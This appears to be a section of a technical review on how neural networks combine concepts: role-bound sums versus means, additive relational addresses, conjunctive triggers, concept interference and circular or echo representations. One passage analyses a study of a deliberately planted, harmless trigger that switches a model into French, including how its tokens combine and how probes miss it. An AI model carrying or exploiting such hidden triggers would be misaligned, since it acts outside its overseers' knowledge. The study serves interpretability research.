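McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this idea with a method called DISCOVER. They assume that a network's vector for an input has the form

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $W$ turns the grid into a vector of the right length and $b$ is a constant. They choose the roles in advance and fit everything else so that the formula matches the network's own vectors as closely as possible. Then they put the formula's vectors in place of the real ones and check whether the network still gives correct answers.

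The first experiments used small recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role gave its position from both ends of the list, the networks still answered correctly on at least 99.98% of test lists. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to a plain sum of letters, worked poorly for these networks but well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. Whether a network's code departs from a plain sum can therefore depend on what the task requires.

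They then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They replaced the hidden states for all the variable text in the input, at every layer. With the best choice of roles, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. In that version, each token's state includes all the earlier tokens as well as itself, and each role combines the positions of two tokens. This gives the formula a great many roles, but that alone doesn't guarantee a good fit. In the letter tasks, 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than 21 based on position.

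If the representation is a sum of parts that each encode a word in a particular role, an experimenter can subtract one part and add another. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the part for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the part for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. The model then behaved as if the economists were the polite ones.

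| Edit to GPT-OSS-20b | Success |
|---|---|
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in code | 95.0% |
| Average over all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

Most of the edits in the table did better than the average, so some of the others must have failed considerably more often.

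Editing a word's own token was nearly enough to replace it with another word, but changing the word's role usually required edits to later tokens too. An experimenter who looks only at the token for "polite" could find a clean additive effect for the word and miss most of the information about what it modifies.

McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the networks store each pairing of a word and a role separately. They fitted the formula without certain pairings, such as the letter C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. If a network stored every pairing separately, the other pairings would reveal nothing about the missing ones. With three pairings missing from a list, the formula could then only match the three leftover letters to the three empty places at random, which is right one time in six. It did much better than this in every case except arithmetic in GPT-OSS-20b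 and one kind of small transformer on one of the letter tasks.

### What the fit says about sums and means

These results are good evidence that models represent words in roles, but weaker evidence that the vectors add exactly. Most of the scores count correct answers and do not measure the gap between predicted and actual vectors. Zhang and McCoy do measure that gap, for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The role-bound sum explained over 90% of the variance in the vectors of three embedding models. It explained over 60% in three language models, for which they used the state at the sentence's final period. Up to 40% of the variance in those states could come from interactions or anything else the formula leaves out.

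Zhang and McCoy also measured the shift caused by changing a sentence's subject. In the embedding model ModernBERT, the same change made in different sentences produced shifts with an average cosine of 0.89. If the shifts are equally long, about 89% of their squared length is shared. These shifts are much closer to additive than the noun-to-verb shifts Houghton and colleagues studied, where the shared part was 25% to 41%.

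Neither study can distinguish a sum from a mean. Every subject-verb-object sentence has three parts, so dividing by three would only rescale the fitted vectors. The lists in DISCOVER vary in length, but when roles are defined by position from both ends, "first of three" and "first of five" are different roles. The formula can give the second a shorter vector, so it would fit a model that averages its list items just as well as one that adds them.

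Roles that count only from the end of the list don't allow this, because the last item has the same role in a list of any length. For the list-reversing networks, these roles worked nearly as well as the two-ended roles, which suggests that those networks add. However, a score based on correct answers might not reveal a change in vector length.

McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from the state at the final period. It reproduced 71% of complex sentences exactly from the real middle-layer states of GPT-OSS-20b, and 96% from the formula's replacements. They conclude that the real states are a noisy version of a role-bound sum. But the formula receives every word and role as input, so it can also supply words that the real state no longer contains.

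### Order without roles

A model could keep track of order with nothing more than unequal weights. *Order by Scale* reports a small attention-only transformer that does this. Its code is a weighted sum in which the relative size of the two contributions indicates which item came first. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 (chosen here for illustration), the earlier words give

$$0.7\,(2,1) + 0.3\,(1,3) = (1.7,\,1.6), \qquad 0.7\,(1,3) + 0.3\,(2,1) = (1.3,\,2.4)$$

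The weights sum to 1, so this is still an average, but with unequal weights. Pooling the results for both orders would remove the only evidence of an order effect.

Swapping the words can show which kind of code a model uses. The two results above differ by $(0.4, -0.8)$, which points in the same direction as the difference between the words' own vectors, $(1, -2)$. With role binding, the two orders can instead differ in a direction that neither word has alone.

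A code based on size is ambiguous because it uses strength to represent both how active an item is and its place in the order. A strongly active second item could look like a weakly active first one. The code also complicates measurement with sparse autoencoders, because researchers often read their output as a list of features that are on or off. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* examined a toy model of the same kind and found features whose exact strength corresponded to the order of the inputs.

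### Addresses made of an entity and a relation

A text that states several facts raises a similar problem. After "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London", a model has to match each city to the right person. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on artificial facts of this kind and worked out how it solves the task. At each fact, the first layer writes an address, which is roughly the sum of a vector for the entity and a vector for the relation, and separately writes the answer. The second layer finds the address that matches the question and retrieves the answer stored there.

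The additive formula explained 99.8% of the variance in the addresses. Patching the addresses made the model give the answer from a different fact, so the model uses them. But every address combines one entity with one relation, so an average would have fitted as well as a sum.

A sum can identify one particular combination. For example, suppose a stored address scores one point for each part it shares with the question "Where does Alice live?" and each point multiplies its attention weight by about 148 ($e^5$).

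| Stored fact | Points | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Where Alice lives | 2 | 98.7% |
| Where Alice works | 1 | 0.7% |
| Where Bob lives | 1 | 0.7% |
| Where Bob works | 0 | Under 0.01% |

The addresses and the scores are exactly additive. Softmax then gives nearly all of the attention to an item that leads by one point. An experimenter would therefore measure addition in the hidden state but find that the answer depends on having both parts together.

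### Fixed expressions and pieces of words

Role binding works for new combinations, but the meaning of a phrase like "social security" belongs to that particular pair of words. The embedding tests showed that a compound's vector is about as close to the mean of its words' vectors when its meaning is opaque as when it isn't. A model could still have neurons for particular compounds. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for neurons that fire for 21 compounds but not for their separate words. They found that several neurons in the early layers tend to represent a compound together, and that each of these neurons also responds to unrelated phrases.

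For such a neuron, each word alone has almost no effect and the pair has a large one, so the interaction term is positive. But a positive interaction isn't enough to identify a fixed expression. The response should also disappear when the words are separated, and it shouldn't be predictable from the effects of either word in other pairs.

The same issue arises inside words, because a tokenizer splits many words into pieces with no meaning of their own. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, provide some evidence on how the pieces combine. They studied a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during training. When a certain sequence of three Latin words follows an English text, the model continues in French. The tokenizer splits the three words into nine tokens.

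Kulumba and colleagues measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. The median was −0.7 without the nine-token trigger and 5.5 with it. With the trigger's tokens in random order, it was −0.5. The tokens raised the median by 6.2 in the right order and by 0.2 when scrambled. If the effects of isolated tokens added or averaged, the two increases would be equal.

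Rearranging whole words made much less difference. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and 96.2% to 96.6% of the time in four of the other five orders. Only the complete reversal was much worse, at 69.8%. (A success rate this close to 100% could hide larger changes in the logits.)

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that attention first joins the pieces into words and then adds the words together at the last token. They located this process with activation patching, replacing the trigger's embeddings with noise and then restoring the real state at the last token, one layer at a time. Most of the recovery came from restoring a layer between 3 and 7, out of 32. Many attention heads contributed, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect.

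This timing is consistent with the pooling experiments by Aljaafari and colleagues, where averaging a word's tokens usually did the most damage in the first layers. But the separate step from pieces to words is an inference from the reordering results. Scrambling both changed the order of the pieces and separated pieces of the same word, so we can't tell which change mattered. Reversing the pieces within each word would change their order but keep them together, which would help distinguish the two effects.

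### Responses that need every part

Suppose a response occurs only when several parts are all present. Each part alone then has no effect, so the sum and the mean of the single effects are both zero, and the interaction term equals the whole joint effect. If the response is an increase, the interaction is positive, whereas averaging positive effects makes it negative.

Kulumba and colleagues write that the order of the words in a three-word trigger doesn't matter as long as all three are present. Their experiments never leave out a word, so they don show whether the trigger's effect departs from an average or sum of the words' separate effects. The table shows how several rules could produce a joint effect of 6.

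| Words present | Each word adds 2 | Any two words are enough | All three are necessary | Mean rule, each word alone has 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Two | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Reordering the words tests only the bottom row, where all the rules predict the same result. The finding that order mostly doesn't matter is consistent with addition, as they note, but equally consistent with averaging or a strict requirement for all three words. Distinguishing these rules would require eight prompts: one with no trigger words, three with one word, three with two and one with all three. Testing the words singly would not be enough, because it would not show whether two words suffice.

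The scale of measurement can also make separate effects look like a conjunction. Suppose the log-odds of a French continuation start at −6 and each of three words adds exactly 3. The probability of French is then 0.2% with no words, 4.7% with one, 50% with two and 95.3% with three. The three single effects sum to about 13 percentage points, but the three words together raise the probability by 95 points. This looks like a large positive interaction on the probability scale, even though the effects simply add on the log-odds scale.

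A ReLU unit can also activate only when all three words are present, just as the earlier one activated only when both components were. If its input is −2.5 at baseline and each word adds 1, only the full trigger brings it above zero.

The same unit couldn't do this if the hidden state followed the mean rule. Its input for the full trigger would be the average of its inputs for the three words alone, which are all −1.5, so it would also be −1.5. In general, the average of negative numbers is negative, so a unit that is off for every part stays off for the whole. A network can avoid this limit with more than one layer or with normalization, which can enlarge some parts of the state as others shrink. But a unit that detects a conjunction directly from an unnormalized state is evidence that the state isn't a mean of its parts.

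An experimenter who measures the wrong direction can miss a conjunction in the middle of a network. Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish French text from English. In much of the middle and late network, the classifiers labelled the triggered states as English. Yet replacing the last token's state at any of the layers tested removed nearly all of the switch to French. Measuring only a French direction in those layers would therefore have shown almost no joint effect.

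They infer that the trigger's signal is perpendicular to the direction for ordinary French, which may be too specific. When they computed a French direction from 30 pairs of sentences, different pairs gave inconsistent directions in the layers where the signal was hidden. The classifiers clearly miss the signal, but those layers had no stable French direction for it to be perpendicular to.

### Interference between concepts

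When concept directions overlap, as they must in a model with more concepts than dimensions, a combination can cause errors that none of its parts causes alone. Suppose the directions for concepts $A$ and $B$ are at right angles, and each has a cosine of 0.4 with the direction for a third concept, $C$. The reading along $C$ is 0.4 when either $A$ or $B$ is present alone and 0.8 when both are present. If a later layer detects $C$ whenever the reading exceeds 0.5, it will wrongly detect $C$ only when $A$ and $B$ are present together.

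The hidden state and the reading along $C$ are both exactly additive here. The departure from a sum comes from the threshold, as with the trigger, but training need not have favoured this particular conjunction. Averaging would keep the false reading at 0.4, but it would also halve the true readings of $A$ and $B$ from 1 to 0.5, making them harder to detect.

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap between concepts' vectors predicts mistakes on combined concepts. In theory, a decoder can recover the active concepts exactly despite the overlap, as long as few are active at once and there is no noise. Lu and colleagues propose that real models fall short of this, so they should fail more often on combinations of overlapping concepts. Their score for a combination depends on the absolute cosines between its concepts' vectors. When each concept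 in a pair has a single vector, ranking pairs by this score is the same as ranking them by absolute cosine.

The first experiments used small transformers trained on artificial commands such as "jump twice". For every model with accuracy between 20% and 99%, ranking commands by overlap identified the difficult ones better than a random order did. Overlap and difficulty were also related among commands of similar length, so length doesn't fully explain the relation.

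Next they tested Llama-3.2-3B on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. To rule out missing knowledge as a cause of errors, they kept only cases in which the model could answer both steps separately. They computed the overlap between two vectors, one from each single-step question, without using the combined question. Accuracy fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions with similar overlap. This correlation uses group averages, so it doesn't show that overlap predicts the results for individual questions equally well.

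In a third test, Lu and colleagues asked a model for facts in different languages. They compared the vector for the English version of each question with a set of directions for the target language. Within each language, higher overlap again predicted more mistakes. This is a useful control because a comparison between languages could simply reflect how much text the model had seen in each.

In the Llama tests, the raw vectors mostly reflected the kind of prompt, so the overlap between concepts became informative only after Lu and colleagues subtracted the average vector for each kind. The shared part that inflates cosines for phrases causes the same problem here.

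The experiments measure wrong answers and do not compare the combined hidden state with the sum or mean of its parts, so they can't show which rule the state follows. They also don't establish that overlap causes the errors, because questions with similar vectors might be difficult for another reason. A stronger test would change the angle between two concepts' internal vectors and check whether the model's accuracy changes.

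Overlap isn't always harmful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied rarely active, uncorrelated features, where interference is usually something to minimize. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that when features are correlated, overlap can instead help a model recover them. A high cosine is therefore a reason to test a combination, but it doesn't determine whether the combination will fail.

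### Concepts with more than one direction

Some concepts need more than one dimension. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose the days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. The mean of the vectors for Monday and Wednesday then points exactly towards Tuesday and has length 0.62, and their sum points the same way and has length 1.25. A text about a Monday and a Wednesday could therefore look like a text about a Tuesday, unless the model keeps the two days at different tokens or binds them to different roles.

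A phrase such as "two days after" also has no fixed effect on such a circle. It should turn Monday into Wednesday and Thursday into Saturday, but these shifts point in almost opposite directions (their cosine is −0.90). No fixed vector could produce both, whatever its weight, and the average shift over all seven starting days is zero. The right operation is a rotation, which is simple and predictable but isn't a sum or a mean.

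Wattenberg and Viégas warn about a different complication, in which one concept has several vectors. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

If $v$ is the vector for toxic language, then a toxic current word contributes $v$ and a toxic previous word contributes $Av$. The paper calls these "echo" vectors. In its idealized example, a sparse autoencoder would list $v$ and $Av$ as separate features, although both represent the same concept.

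Echo vectors might explain why the best direction for detecting a property sometimes differs from the best one for changing it. A toxicity detector trained on the state at a neutral last word might learn the echo vector $Av$, since any toxicity came from the word before. Subtracting $Av$ from every state would then remove the trace of the previous word's toxicity but not the toxicity of the current word. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative.

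If models do have echo vectors, these vectors could make addition look like averaging. Suppose that $v$ and $Av$ both have length 1 and are at right angles. One toxic word gives a reading of 1 along $v$, and two toxic words in a row still give a reading of 1. The mean rule predicts this for a repeated component, while the sum rule predicts 2. But the state contains both contributions at full strength, and the length of its shift has grown from 1 to 1.41. An experimenter would see the second contribution only by measuring the whole vector, or by first finding where the model puts the concept when it comes from the previous word.
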